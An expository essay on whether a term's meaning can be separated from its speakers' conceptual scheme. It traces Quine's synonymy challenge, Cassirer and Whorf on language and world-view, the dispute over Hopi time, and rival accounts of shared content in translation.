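# Whether the meaning of a term can be separated from its speakers' conceptual scheme: the Cassirer–Whorf challenge to translation

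## Quine's challenge to synonymy, and the terms it uses

Translators and dictionary makers assume that a word in one language can mean the same as a word in another. The French word *lapin*, for example, means the same as the English word "rabbit". Both words pick out the same animals, but that isn't enough to give them the same meaning, because two expressions can pick out the same thing and still differ in meaning. A common explanation of their shared meaning is that they express one idea, or content, which both groups of speakers have in mind and each language puts in its own way.

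That answer faces a difficulty if people who speak very different languages also divide up the world differently, because there may then be no common content for their words to express. The American philosopher and logician W. V. Quine (1953) stated this difficulty in one paragraph of *From a Logical Point of View*, crediting the underlying point to the German philosopher Ernst Cassirer and the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf. The paragraph comes near the end of "The Problem of Meaning in Linguistics", an essay Quine revised from a lecture to the Linguistics Forum at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in August 1951.

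### Reference, meaning and conceptual schemes

A singular term, such as "Evening Star", is meant to name one object, and the object it names is its *reference*. A general term, such as "rabbit", does not name anything, but it is true of each of many things. The class of all those things is its *extension*.

A term's meaning differs from both what it names and its extension, the set of things it is true of. Quine borrows his main example from the German logician Gottlob Frege. "Evening Star" and "Morning Star" both name the planet Venus. If the two phrases also had the same meaning, the Babylonian astronomer who probably discovered this could have done so by reflecting on his own words, without watching the sky. General terms behave in a similar way. If every creature with a heart also has kidneys, and vice versa, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" have the same extension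 but still differ in meaning.

A good translation must therefore do more than preserve reference. If a foreign phrase refers to Venus, "Evening Star" might translate it well and "Morning Star" badly, even though both names refer to that planet.

*Synonymy* is sameness of meaning between two expressions, within one language or across two. Quine wants to discuss it without treating "meanings" as things that exist in their own right. In his view, saying that two words are synonymous because they share a meaning, and that this meaning is an idea in the mind, only seems to explain synonymy. He compares it to Molière's joke about a doctor who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to put people to sleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* quotes a later version of the same attitude, that meaning deserves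 clarification but is a poor tool for clarifying anything else. Quine keeps two questions that linguists work on. Grammarians ask which strings of sounds have meaning in a language, and lexicographers ask which strings are alike in meaning. His challenge is to synonymy itself, the part of the old notion of meaning that lexicographers cannot do without.

A *conceptual scheme* is the way a speaker or community divides the world into things, properties, kinds, times and so on. In one of Quine's examples, two philosophers consider red houses, red roses and red sunsets. One holds that these all have a further thing, redness, in common, while the other holds that there are only the houses, roses and sunsets, each of them red. Quine counts this as a basic difference in conceptual scheme, even though the two can talk to each other perfectly well about politics and the weather. On a larger scale,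 he contrasts a scheme of physical objects with one that contains only momentary sensations. He thinks people can change their scheme bit by bit, but nobody can step outside all schemes and compare one with a reality that no one has conceptualized.

### The lexicographer and the Kalaba speaker

Quine presents the problem as fieldwork in which an English-speaking lexicographer studies speakers of Kalaba, an invented language. He borrowed Kalaba from the American linguist Kenneth Pike, whose *On Planning for a Monolingual Demonstration* (1996) describes a live version of such fieldwork. Pike would have a speaker of a language unknown to the analyst brought onto a platform. The analyst points at props he has brought, tries to get the speaker to name or describe them, and writes down the answers in phonetic script. From these he tries to work out some of the language's sounds, grammar and reference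 without using any translation.

Quine's lexicographer starts from the rough idea that two expressions are synonymous if similar situations prompt people to utter them and if they have similar effects on hearers. For simplicity, Quine considers only the prompting situations.

No two situations are alike in every way, so the lexicographer has to find the features that matter. Up to a point this is ordinary science. She notes what a Kalaba speaker says and what else is going on, guesses which feature of the scene prompts the utterance, and checks the guess by further observation or even by experiment. It helps that, being human, she already knows what sort of thing tends to interest people. Once she has fair evidence that a Kalaba sentence goes with certain circumstances, she looks for an English sentence that goes with the same ones and conjectures that the two are synonymous.

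Much of what prompts an utterance was put in the speaker by earlier surroundings and cannot be seen in the present scene. Quine thinks this is partly good, because it hides from the lexicographer the training that led the speaker to make these particular noises and not others. If the past supplied only this training in vocabulary and syntax, she could observe a Kalaba speaker and an English speaker in the same surroundings and assume that they differed only in how they said things. Everything that mattered to synonymy would be observable, and the method would run smoothly. But people also bring from the past their ways of sorting and explaining what they see.

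### Three claims in one passage

This is where Cassirer and Whorf come in. They have stressed, Quine writes, that "there is in principle no separating language from the rest of the world", and he adds that he means the world as the speaker conceives it. The next few lines run together three claims that are worth pulling apart:

1. The inseparability claim: nobody can, even in principle, tell a language apart from the world as its speakers conceive it.
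2. Basic differences between languages go, "as likely as not", with differences in how speakers divide the world into things and properties, time and space, elements, forces, spirits and so on.
3. Anyone who calls expressions of two radically different languages synonymous assumes that words and syntax vary while the content stays fixed. This fixed-content assumption is a fiction.

The inseparability claim does not imply that language creates the world. Quine holds that people cannot talk about the world without already imposing on it some conceptual scheme that comes with their language, but elsewhere in the same book he warns against concluding that what exists depends on words. He points out that anyone who sees Naples bears a name that forms a true sentence when put in front of "sees Naples", yet there is nothing linguistic about seeing Naples.

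The claim about differences between languages is more modest, since "as likely as not" suggests something like even odds. It also concerns actual languages, so fieldwork and experiments could count for or against it. Quine offers no such evidence and describes no language in support. His bibliography lists one work by each man, Cassirer's *Language and Myth* and Whorf's "Time, space and language", and readers have to look there for the supporting argument.

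Quine wavers slightly on how bad the fixed-content assumption is. He first writes that it is not clear, even in principle, that the assumption makes sense, then in the same sentence makes the stronger charge that it is a fiction. He limits this charge, "at least" for the moment, to radically different languages, so it may well not apply to *lapin* and "rabbit".

Quine's challenge depends on combining two claims, that conceptual schemes differ and that no one can, even in principle, subtract the scheme to see what the words alone contribute. If the inseparability claim were true but everyone on earth shared one scheme, a lexicographer could safely treat content as fixed. If schemes differed widely but a linguist could describe a people's scheme separately from their language, she could say where two languages express the same content and where they do not, and add a footnote where no English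 sentence quite fits. Translation would be difficult, and some of it might be impossible, but it would still make sense to ask whether two sentences had the same content.

### Why better evidence would not help

Quine insists that the difficulty lies in what synonymy is, not merely in uncovering the hidden part of a speaker's past. If the hidden past were the only difficulty, lexicographers would often make mistakes, but they would be in the same position as a historian who may never find out what a king had for breakfast but knows what would make her guess right.

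Suppose, to use an example that is not in the essay, that a Kalaba speaker utters a sentence whenever someone in the village has a fever, and that he grew up believing that a fever is a visit from a spirit. The lexicographer could translate the sentence as "She has a fever" or as "A spirit is visiting her", since the same occasions prompt either one. Even with all the evidence she could want, including a full record of the speaker's childhood, she would learn that he believes in the spirit and how he came to believe in it, but she would still have to decide whether the belief is part of what his sentence means or just something he thinks about fevers. To decide that, she needs to know which parts of a speaker's past count towards meaning, which a definition of synonymy was supposed to specify.

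This is why Quine speaks of a problem in "coherently stating the lexicographer's purpose". Under the rough definition, the lexicographer matches sentences that go with situations similar in the respects that matter. Some of those respects lie inside the speaker, whose language and view of the world developed together. If the two cannot be separated, no one can complete the definition by excluding the speaker's view of the world and keeping his language.

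The lexicographer could decide that beliefs about spirits never count and apply that rule consistently. This would give her a usable procedure, but it would not show that the two sentences had been synonymous all along, and another lexicographer could choose a different rule.

### What all speakers share

Quine explains how translators nevertheless make a start on unknown languages. The lexicographer's "entering wedge", he says, is that people in all cultures share many basic ways of dividing up their environment. Anyone is likely to see a rabbit, an apple or a breadfruit first as one whole thing rather than as a collection of smaller parts or a fragment of something larger, though a sophisticated person could defend either alternative. Everyone tends to pick out a moving mass against a still background and pay special attention to it. People probably also draw much the same boundaries around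 striking kinds of weather, and perhaps around some inner states, such as hunger.

As long as the lexicographer keeps to this shared fund, she can assume that she and the Kalaba speaker differ only in how they say things. The fixed-content assumption is harmless here because the contents more or less coincide.

Another essay in the book shows more clearly how much depends on the shared fund. Quine imagines someone who points at a river in ancient Lydia and says its name, "Cayster". The gesture alone doesn't settle whether he is naming the river, the water now flowing past (half of which will be scattered about the Aegean Sea in two days), or any of countless odder collections of momentary things. If he points again on other days and at other places along the bank, he rules out more and more of the alternatives. But the learner arrives at the river partly through "his own tendency to favor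 the most natural groupings". Pointing works between strangers to the extent that they share this tendency.

Quine says that one may presume the shared fund, but he cites no studies of it, and his list of examples is short and cautious. The presumption does fit what Pike describes, since an analyst who carries his own props onto the platform can choose objects that anyone would see as single things. Success with such props would show that translation can begin, but not how a translator should handle talk of spirits, kinship or time.

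Because the lexicographer learns her first words by pointing, she may at this early stage mistake the object pointed at for the word's meaning. Quine returns to the Evening Star to show that even where the two cultures overlap most, a translator can identify the right object and still get the meaning wrong.

### Nothing to be right or wrong about

The lexicographer starts with a stock of Kalaba sentences paired with English ones, most of them about conspicuous objects. She breaks the Kalaba sentences into shorter elements and gives each element a tentative English translation that fits the existing pairs. Then she uses those translations to predict what new combinations of the elements will mean, and checks for conflicts with what people say. The further a sentence gets from reports of what everyone can see, the less clear it is what would count as a conflict. She relies more and more on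 imagining herself in the Kalaba speaker's place, with her own European outlook intact, and on keeping her system of translations simple.

All scientists go beyond their observations and prefer simple theories, so lexicographers are not at fault merely for doing the same. Quine contrasts their work with reconstructing Hercules from his foot, as in the Latin saying. Someone who infers the body from the foot may get it wrong, but there is a body to be wrong about. With a finished dictionary, until someone defines synonymy, there is "nothing for the lexicographer to be right or wrong about".

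The grammarian is somewhat better off than the lexicographer. Her task is to describe all the strings of sounds that people could utter in a language without striking other speakers as bizarre. Quine worries about the word "could", since there are infinitely many such strings and people will only ever utter a finite number. The grammarian has to extrapolate to the rest by the simplest rules she can find. Still, her grammar fails if it excludes something people ordinarily say or allows something they find bizarre. The lexicographer has far fewer checks of this kind, and outside the shared fund it is hard to say what they would be.

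Quine's conclusion is conditional. He leaves open whether synonymy can be defined, and even suggests what form a useful definition might take. Synonymy may be a matter of degree, in which case linguists would ask whether *a* is more synonymous with *b* than *c* is with *d*, instead of whether *a* is synonymous with *b*. This four-place relation is *comparative synonymy*. It would allow a translation to be better than its rivals without being perfect, which is surely how most translators think of their work. The essay does not make Quine's later and more radical claim that translation is indeterminate, or, as Gary Kemp puts it, that there is no one right way to portray a person's language.

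But Quine points out that calling synonymy a matter of degree does not explain it. Judging that two expressions are more or less synonymous requires a criterion, just as judging that they are synonymous does. In both cases, he thinks the main obstacle is that people have not decided what they are trying to do when they translate a Kalaba statement that goes beyond reporting the visible surroundings.

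## What Cassirer and Whorf claimed about language and the world

Quine cites Cassirer and Whorf for the same point, but they were answering different questions. Ernst Cassirer (1874–1945), a philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, asked how anyone comes to have objects to talk about. Benjamin Lee Whorf (1897–1941), who worked for a fire insurance company and studied Native American languages alongside his job, asked whether people who speak very different languages think differently about time and matter.

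### Cassirer on naming

The Cassirer book that Quine lists is *Language and Myth*, a short study published in German in 1925 and translated by the American philosopher Susanne Langer in 1946. It belongs with Cassirer's main work, *The Philosophy of Symbolic Forms* (1923–9), which starts from Kant's argument that the mind contributes to the objects people experience, because sense impressions become experience of things only when the mind orders them in space and time and under concepts such as cause. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Cassirer (1874-1945)*, Cassirer wanted to complete and correct Kant's programme by extending it to myth, religion, language and art. Langer (1946) says in her *Translator's Preface* that he studied the forms of feeling and imagination as closely as those of perception and logic.

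A *symbolic form*, such as language, myth, art or science, is one of the ways people give shape to their experience. Cassirer (1946), in *Language and Myth*, calls each of them "a particular way of seeing". He rejects the idea that reality comes ready-made and that words, myths and pictures can only be poor copies of it. In his view, people see nothing except through some form, so philosophers should ask how the forms depend on one another rather than what things are like apart from all of them.

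Cassirer's argument about words begins with a textbook account of how people acquire general ideas, such as the idea of a sheep. They compare several objects, set aside the features that differ and keep the ones the objects share. Cassirer (1925), in *Sprache und Mythos*, the German original, replies that they must already have picked out some features to compare. A sheep is white, woolly, four-legged, noisy and smaller than a house, and the impressions alone do not tell an observer which of these to notice. Cassirer thinks people first distinguish such features in naming things, rather than finding them already there as features. On his view, people must have done some of this naming before they can compare and classify deliberately, and even scientists and philosophers begin with objects as their language presents them.

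Much of this comes from Wilhelm von Humboldt (1767–1835), a Prussian scholar who studied languages from the Americas to the Pacific. Humboldt held that the real difference between languages is one of "world-perspectives" (Cassirer's translation in *An Essay on Man*, 1944) rather than sounds or signs. He wrote that each language draws a circle around its people, which a person can leave only by stepping into the circle of another.

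Cassirer explains Humboldt's view with the example of the moon. The Greek word *mēn* presents the moon as the thing that measures, presumably because people reckoned months by it, while the Latin *luna* presents it as the thing that shines. Both words name the same object, but each reflects a different choice of what mattered about it. Cassirer concludes that words stand for concepts the mind has formed, never simply for objects as people perceive them, and that which concepts the mind forms depends on where it directs its attention.

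Cassirer's moon example is weaker evidence for a difference in world view. *Mēn* and *luna* are like Quine's "Morning Star" and "Evening Star", which have one reference and two meanings, and a speaker can use both of those without having two conceptual schemes. Right after the moon, Cassirer gives three Sanskrit names for the elephant, which describe it as the animal that drinks twice, the one with two teeth and the one with a hand. A single speaker could attend to each feature in turn. A Roman who said *luna* also probably wasn't thinking about shining, just as English speakers who say "breakfast" rarely think about ending a fast. The origin of a word may show what struck the people who coined it, but it is weak evidence of what later speakers think.

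Cassirer had a different objection to Humboldt. If people reach a view of the world only through language, Humboldt cannot use that view to explain why their language picks out certain features without arguing in a circle. Cassirer looked for a way out by comparing words with myths. He borrowed from the German classical scholar Hermann Usener the idea of a "momentary god", which comes into being when one thing overwhelms one person at one moment. A missionary among the Ewe of West Africa had recorded such stories. In one, a farmer looking for water drives his knife into damp earth, drinks the reddish liquid that comes out and feels restored, and from then on the spring is a divinity for him and his family. The god outlasts the feeling that produced it. Cassirer thought words began in a similar way, when need, hope or fear concentrated people's attention on one thing and a name fixed it so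 that they could come back to it.

On this theory, people group things under a word by their role in human activity, not by how alike they look. Cassirer reports that the Herero, cattle herders in southern Africa, had a word for sowing that in related languages means hoeing. They despised both jobs, so they had little reason to distinguish them. The Tarahumara of Mexico used one word for dancing and working, since they danced to make the crops grow. In New Guinea, speakers of one language had a word for a tough grass whose roots, they believed, held the ground together during earthquakes. When Europeans brought nails, the speakers used the same word for them, and then for wire and iron bars.

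Cassirer took these cases from other people's reports and chose them because they fit. People also name things by their looks, as English speakers did when they called a computer's pointing device a mouse. Cassirer also concedes that people who use one word for dancing and working can see the difference perfectly well. If so, a shared word does not show that speakers fail to tell two things apart, and an observer can describe what they see separately from what they call it.

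### What Cassirer's claim covers

Cassirer's main claim is about the conditions for having objects at all. It doesn't imply that Greeks and Romans will behave differently under a full moon, so an experiment that found no difference would not refute it. It also gives no reason to expect large differences between languages, because every language meets those conditions.

Evidence can still bear on it, though, because Cassirer ties it to claims about creatures without language. He grants that animals pick out whatever their drives direct them to, such as food. But he thinks the object stops being present to the animal as soon as the drive is satisfied, and that only a symbol can keep it present. A dog that waits at the door for its owner looks like a counterexample.

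Cassirer's later account of children is more plausible. He describes a child's early perceptions as vague and shifting until they gather around a name "as a fixed center, a focus of thought". He compares the child's first names to the stick a blind person uses to feel the way. The comparison suits a weaker thesis than his own, since a stick helps someone find things that are already there.

Cassirer held that people draw boundaries by naming, but he could still explain why speakers of unrelated languages share Quine's fund of rabbits, apples and breadfruit, and why they all see a rabbit first as one whole thing. He could say that naming follows interest and action, and that people everywhere need to catch, eat and avoid much the same things. We would then expect speakers to agree about rabbits and disagree about rites and farm work. Quine expects roughly the same pattern, with the lexicographer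 succeeding in the first case and struggling in the second.

Cassirer also does not conclude that translation must fail. In a chapter of *An Essay on Man*, he asks what unites all languages. Linguists had found no single system of nouns, verbs and tenses common to them all, so he looks for unity in their function. He argues that two languages can differ greatly in their sounds and parts of speech and still accomplish the same task in their speakers' lives. This suggests that a translator could try to preserve what people do with an expression, without assuming that both versions share one fixed content. But Cassirer gives no criterion for when two expressions do the same task, and Quine's lexicographer lacks just this kind of criterion.

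### Whorf's fires

Quine lists a piece by Whorf called "Time, space and language". Whorf's *The Relation of Habitual Thought and Behavior to Language* (1941) covers the same subjects, but it begins with his job analysing reports on how fires started. He had analysed hundreds of them, looking for physical causes such as faulty wiring, and he came to think that people had sometimes been careless because of the names they used for things.

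People take great care around full gasoline drums, for example, but they smoke and toss away cigarette stubs around "empty" ones, which may be more dangerous because they contain explosive vapour. Whorf points out that people call a container empty once its usual contents are gone, but that they also use "empty" to mean null or inert. So they call the drum empty because the gasoline has gone, and then behave as if nothing were left inside. At a distillation plant, workers let fire get close to insulation they knew as "spun limestone". Acid fumes had made it flammable, and Whorf thinks the "-stone" in the name reassured them.

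These cases involve a few words of one language, and they do not illustrate the inseparability claim. Whorf's explanation compares the word "empty" with a fact the word leaves out, so he has to say that the drum contains vapour, and he can say so in plain English. His claim that the word influenced how someone treated the drum also assumes that the word and the drum are separate.

### Hopi and "Standard Average European"

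Whorf suspected that grammar had a wider influence than individual words, because people use it constantly and rarely notice it. To get some distance from his own grammar, he studied Hopi, the language of a Pueblo people in Arizona, and compared it with English, French and German. He found so little difference among the European languages on the points that interested him that he grouped them as "Standard Average European", or SAE.

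Whorf's first contrast concerns counting. English uses the same grammar for "ten men" and "ten days". Ten men can stand together on a street corner, but a person experiences only one day, today, and remembers or imagines the other nine. Whorf thinks the shared grammar leads speakers to picture the days as a collection too, and a length of time as a row of units, "like a row of bottles". He reports that Hopi speakers use plurals and cardinal numbers (one, two, three) only for things that could form a group. For days they use ordinals (first, second, third) with a singular noun, though he adds later that the Hopi word for day is not really a noun. Where an English speaker says "They stayed ten days", a Hopi speaker says something like "They left after the tenth day". Whorf compares this to counting the visits of one man who keeps coming back, instead of counting several men.

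Whorf draws another contrast using mass nouns, such as "water" and "meat", which have no ordinary plural and refer to something without definite boundaries. To talk about a particular amount, English speakers add a container or a shape, as in "a glass of water" or "a lump of dough". A glass of water consists of a container and its contents, and Whorf thinks the parallel wording leads people to understand "a lump of dough" the same way, as a shape with formless stuff in it. He thinks this is why Europeans find the philosophical idea of matter so obvious. According to Whorf, Hopi has no mass nouns. Its speakers say the equivalent of "a water" and "a meat", and the noun itself implies a suitable container or shape.

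These patterns combine in talk about time. SAE speakers treat "summer" and "morning" as nouns. They count summers, and they say "a moment of time" on the model of "a bottle of milk", so time seems like stuff that comes in portions. The corresponding Hopi words are more like adverbs, meaning roughly "when it is morning", and Hopi speakers do not say that summer is hot. Hopi verbs have no tenses like the English past, present and future. Speakers instead choose a verb form according to whether they are reporting something, expecting it or stating a general truth. English speakers constantly use spatial words to describe duration and intensity. Whorf says that Hopi speakers almost never do this, because they have a large class of words, which he calls "tensors", that express duration and intensity directly.

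### Habitual thought and linguistic relativity

Whorf concludes that people do not all get substantially the same concepts of time and matter from experience, and that these concepts depend on the languages in which people developed them. His claim is about *habitual thought*, which includes the analogies that a grammar suggests to its speakers and the give-and-take between their language and the rest of their culture, much of which is not linguistic. He connects the European picture of time with calendars, diaries, history and hourly wages. In the Hopi picture, tomorrow is today coming back a little older, so work done today will still be there tomorrow. Whorf connects this picture with an emphasis on preparation. An official called the Crier Chief announces events in advance, and people practise, pray and repeat the same dance steps for hours.

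Whorf also rejects any "correlation" between language and culture, and says that nobody could infer the existence of Crier Chiefs from the lack of tenses in Hopi. He thinks people probably perceive space in much the same way whatever language they speak, citing experiments by Gestalt psychologists. He leaves open whether a civilization like Europe's could have arisen with a different way of talking about time. He thinks people can get some distance from their habits. He says scientists are working out a new language for phenomena that Newton's concepts don't fit, and that a linguist who studies a remote language finds in it "a mirror held up to our own".

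In other papers Whorf described hidden categories, which speakers follow even though no ending or other regular mark shows which words belong to them. Most English nouns, for example, show their gender only when someone replaces them with "he", "she" or "it". The prefix *un-* is a subtler case. English speakers say "uncover", "uncoil" and "unfasten", but not "unbreak" or "undry". Whorf suggested that the verbs that take this prefix share a meaning to do with covering, enclosing or attaching, which speakers respect without being able to state. A translator working from a list of words and endings would miss this shared meaning.

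Whorf stated his *principle of linguistic relativity* in two articles of 1940. He claimed that markedly different grammars lead their users towards different kinds of observation and different assessments of outwardly similar observations, so they arrive at somewhat different views of the world. In *Science and Linguistics* he added that the same physical evidence does not lead all observers to the same picture of the universe unless their linguistic backgrounds are similar or "can in some way be calibrated".

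This proviso matters because people can have different views of the world and still translate each other if linguists can calibrate their languages, much as one calibrates thermometers. Someone who calibrates a Celsius thermometer against a Fahrenheit one works out which readings correspond, and the difference in scale then does no harm. Whorf did not explain how to calibrate two languages or how far anyone could get. But he explained Hopi in English, which suggests that one can get quite far, and Donald Davidson later used this fact against him.

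### How much support Quine gets

Cassirer argues philosophically about every language, using myths, word histories and other people's ethnography as illustrations. Whorf makes an empirical claim about particular languages, based on his own study of grammar and what he observed of Hopi life. Cassirer comes closer to claiming that a term's meaning cannot be separated from its speakers' conceptual scheme, while Whorf provides possible examples of schemes that differ.

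Quine needs both parts. Even if Cassirer is right that nobody has objects without some language or other symbolic form, it doesn't follow that nobody can tell a particular language apart from the world as its speakers conceive it. Similarly, nobody can take a photograph without a camera, but someone who owns several cameras can work out what each lens contributes. Whorf thinks comparing languages allows something like this. He calls examining one's own language difficult but "feasible", which is hard to reconcile with Quine's "in principle no separating".

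Neither Cassirer nor Whorf calls the fixed-content assumption a fiction. Whorf comes nearest when he says that certain ideas, such as absolute simultaneity, would be very difficult to express under the Hopi conception of time, or even impossible and meaningless. But absolute simultaneity is an idea from physics, and Whorf says that Hopi speakers have ordinary ways to indicate that two events happened together.

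Whorf's more everyday example is more useful to Quine. Suppose English speakers say "They stayed ten days" on just the same occasions as Hopi speakers say, in Hopi, "They left after the tenth day". Whorf calls the Hopi version "the equivalent statement", yet he also thinks it goes with a different picture of time. He never says whether that picture is part of what the words mean, the same question the lexicographer faced about fevers and spirits.

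### Inferring thought from grammar

The linguist and psychologist Eric Lenneberg criticised Whorf's method in *Cognition in Ethnolinguistics* (1953). He pointed out that English speakers can distinguish a drum full of explosive vapour from one that contains only air. Someone who threw a cigarette near the drum may not have known about the vapour, which would explain both why they called the drum "empty" and why they were careless. Whorf could reply that he never said English lacked the words for this distinction, only that the word that came most readily misled people. Fire reports are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Testing them would require people who knew about the vapour and heard different descriptions of the same drum.

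Lenneberg also objected to drawing conclusions about thought from literal translations. Translating a foreign sentence piece by piece can make its speakers seem to think very strangely, as English speakers might if "breakfast" were translated as "break fast". Showing that speakers of two languages think differently requires evidence about their thinking that doesn't come from the grammar.

The philosopher Max Black made a related complaint in *Linguistic Relativity* (1959). People can use *un-* correctly without having the concept of covering and attaching that a linguist needs to state the rule. Black thought Whorf had credited ordinary speakers with his own sophisticated analysis, in cases like this and when he attributed an entire metaphysics to the Hopi.

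Whorf has a partial answer, because he cited behavior as well as grammar, including the long preparations for Hopi ceremonies. He also claimed that Hopi speakers gesture very little, while Europeans illustrate spatial metaphors with their hands, as when they make a grasping movement while talking about grasping an idea. This is the right sort of evidence, but Whorf collected it himself, knowing what he hoped to find. He also supplies a rival explanation for the preparations, his most important observation. The Hopi were a small, isolated farming people with poor soil and little rain, so they had good reason to prepare carefully whatever their grammar was like. Whorf believed that climate, history and language had shaped Hopi life together. That may well be true, but then the preparations do not show how much the language contributed.

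Whorf came close to describing a better test, which would compare how Hopi and Ute speakers think, but he did not make the comparison. In a footnote he says that Hopi and Ute are about as similar as English and German in vocabulary and visible grammar, and he cites the two peoples as proof that language and culture do not correlate. If grammar shapes how people think about time, and Ute resembles Hopi in the relevant ways, then Ute speakers should share some Hopi habits of thought despite their different way of life.

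### The dispute over Hopi time

Critics have also disputed Whorf's description of Hopi. In another paper, *An American Indian Model of the Universe*, published after his death, he wrote that Hopi has no words or constructions that refer directly to what English speakers call time. The linguist Ekkehart Malotki, who did years of fieldwork with Hopi speakers, replied in *Hopi Time* (1983). He opened the book by setting Whorf's statement beside a Hopi sentence about someone who wakes a girl early the next morning, at the hour when people pray to the sun. He then documented Hopi expressions for parts of the day, seasons and other periods, a verb suffix that he analysed as a future tense, and many words for space that speakers also use for time.

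Whorf's defenders, among them the anthropologist John Lucy, answer that he denied only that the Hopi had one particular concept of time, not that they could talk about time. The 1941 essay largely supports them. In it Whorf explains how Hopi speakers count days, say that one event was later than another and talk about the morning. He denies that they treat time as a measurable substance or length. A sentence about waking someone at dawn does not refute that, although it does make the sweeping statement in the other paper look careless.

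This defence does not cover Whorf's 1941 claim that the use of space words for time is "not there" in Hopi, apart from a few traces that he lists in a footnote. That claim is about how people talk, and Malotki's examples contradict it. Whorf held that Europeans picture time as a line or a row partly because they talk about it in spatial terms. If Hopi speakers also talk about time this way, he loses one of his main reasons for thinking that they picture it differently.

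The disagreement about the verb suffix is harder to settle. Malotki calls it a future tense, whereas Whorf says it expresses the speaker's expectation. Since people usually expect what they say will happen, both descriptions fit most of the same sentences. More fieldwork could help. If speakers also used the suffix for something they had once expected but that never happened, "expectation" would look like the better translation. If they used it only for future events, both descriptions would still fit.

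## Synonymy and the assumption that content stays fixed

If one of the rival translations of the Hopi suffix is correct, and not merely convenient, the suffix must have a content that some English expression can share. Philosophers and linguists have given several accounts of what it means for two expressions to share a content. If any of these accounts worked between remote languages, the assumption that content stays fixed would not be a fiction.

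### Swapping one expression for another

A proposal that goes back to Leibniz counts two expressions as synonymous if replacing one with the other in any sentence never changes whether the sentence is true. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) tests this proposal on "bachelor" and "unmarried man". Two apparent counterexamples are the phrase "bachelor of arts" and the true sentence "'Bachelor' has less than ten letters", which becomes false if "unmarried man" replaces the quoted word. Quine sets these cases aside by treating "bachelor of arts" and the quotation as single words, though this requires an account of what a word is. He also asks only for *cognitive synonymy*, the kind that matters to truth, since no two expressions have all the same associations.

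The test still depends on what else speakers can say in the language. In an *extensional* language, any two predicates that are true of the same things can replace each other without affecting the truth of a sentence. Quine describes an extensional language with predicates and a few logical words like "not", "and" and "all", which he thinks is adequate for mathematics and most of science. In this language, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" pass the test if every animal with one organ also has the other. The two phrases differ in meaning, so the test is too weak for such a language.

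The English word "necessarily" makes the test stricter. It is true that, necessarily, all creatures with a heart are creatures with a heart, but false that, necessarily, all creatures with a heart are creatures with kidneys, because an animal could have had one organ without the other. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" now fail the test, as they should, while "bachelor" and "unmarried man" still pass. But this result depends on applying "necessarily" only to *analytic* statements, which are true because of what their words mean. Using the adverb this way requires being able to tell which truths rest on meaning, and synonymy was supposed to help explain that. Quine calls the argument "not flatly circular, but something like it".

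The test cannot be applied between two languages. If someone replaces "rabbit" with *lapin* in "A rabbit ate the lettuce", the result is neither English nor French. Quine calls such mixtures "polyglot jumbles". One could merge the two languages and allow mixed sentences, as Quine suggests when he discusses truth in a foreign language. Stich, in *Dissonant Notes on the Theory of Reference*, objects that the rules of the separate languages do not cover when a German sentence joined to an English one by "if and only if" is true, so this still has to be explained. Similarly, one must already know what *lapin* contributes to "A *lapin* ate the lettuce" to know whether the sentence is true.

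Quine concludes that synonymy holds primarily between long stretches of speech, and only derivatively between words. Dictionaries fit this view. A lexicographer may explain "addled" as "spoiled" and add that people say it of eggs. "Spoiled" alone is a poor synonym, but the whole entry helps a reader paraphrase sentences about eggs. Comparing longer stretches also helps with ambiguous words. "Bank" can mean "riverside" in one sentence and "lending house" in another, although those two phrases are never synonymous.

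### Matching the occasions of use

If translators need to match whole sentences, they might try matching the situations in which people utter them. Quine's lexicographer started from this idea and had trouble with the speaker's hidden past, but the visible part of the situation causes trouble too. In a 1959 review of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, Noam Chomsky pointed out that a person looking at a painting might say that it is Dutch, clashes with the wallpaper or hangs too low, or might ask about last summer's camping trip. These remarks have little in common except the painting in front of the speaker.

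Sentences with the same cognitive meaning can also be used on different occasions. A hospital clerk writes "The patient is deceased" where a friend would say "He's dead". To count the two as synonyms, a linguist has to decide that formality doesn't matter. Whorf's example of the ten-day stay raised the opposite problem, because its sentences are used on the same occasions but may differ in meaning. If the linguist decides which features of a situation matter by asking what the sentences are about, she is using their content to explain what it means for them to have the same content.

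She would do better to ask speakers whether a sentence is true of the scene in front of them, as Quine later proposed, than to wait for them to say it. This removes most differences in tact and formality. She still learns little about a sentence such as "Spirits never sleep", since a believer will give the same answer in front of a rabbit or a river.

### Thoughts and propositions

Gottlob Frege placed shared content outside both speech and the individual mind. *On Sense and Reference* (1892) compares understanding a name to looking at the moon through a telescope. The moon stands for the name's reference, and the image on the observer's retina stands for a private idea. The image inside the telescope stands for the name's *sense*, the way the name presents its object. This image shows the moon from only one place, but anyone can look at it. Frege called the sense of a complete sentence a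 *thought*, and held that humanity has a common store of thoughts that each generation passes on to the next.

Later philosophers usually call such a content a *proposition*. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) explains that they find propositions useful because "The door is open" can be true when one person says it and false when another does, and they want something that is true or false once and for all. People also seem to refer to propositions when they say, for instance, that Tom believes that the door is open. To identify a proposition, a speaker can use what Quine calls an *eternal sentence*, which specifies the door, the time and anything else needed to keep its truth value the same whoever utters it.

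Suppose an English speaker and a Kalaba speaker each utter an eternal sentence. A translator still needs to know whether they have expressed one proposition or two. Positing meanings does not help because, as Quine complained in 1951, it remains unclear "when we have two and when we have one".

By Frege's test, two sentences express different thoughts if someone who understands both could accept one and reject the other. This explains why "Morning Star" and "Evening Star" differ in sense, but the test can give surprising results between languages. Saul Kripke, in *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979), imagined a Frenchman, Pierre, who has heard fine things about London and sincerely says "*Londres est jolie*". He later moves to an ugly part of the city, learns English from his neighbours and denies that "London is pretty", without realizing that this is the place he used to call *Londres*. By ordinary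 standards Pierre understands both sentences, and any dictionary would match them, yet by Frege's test they express different thoughts. One can reply that Pierre doesn't fully understand one of them, but then the test needs a standard of full understanding.

Philosophers can also identify a proposition with the possible circumstances in which it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* credits Carnap with inventing what became this "possible worlds" approach to meaning. The approach gives a definite test for whether two sentences express the same proposition, but the result is sometimes wrong. "Two plus two is four" and "No bachelor is married" would express the same proposition, because both are true in all possible circumstances. A translator applying the approach to a Kalaba sentence would also have to know in which circumstances it is true. Frege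 may be right that thoughts exist independently of anyone's language, but a translator would still have to work out which thought a given sentence expresses.

### A stock of universal meanings

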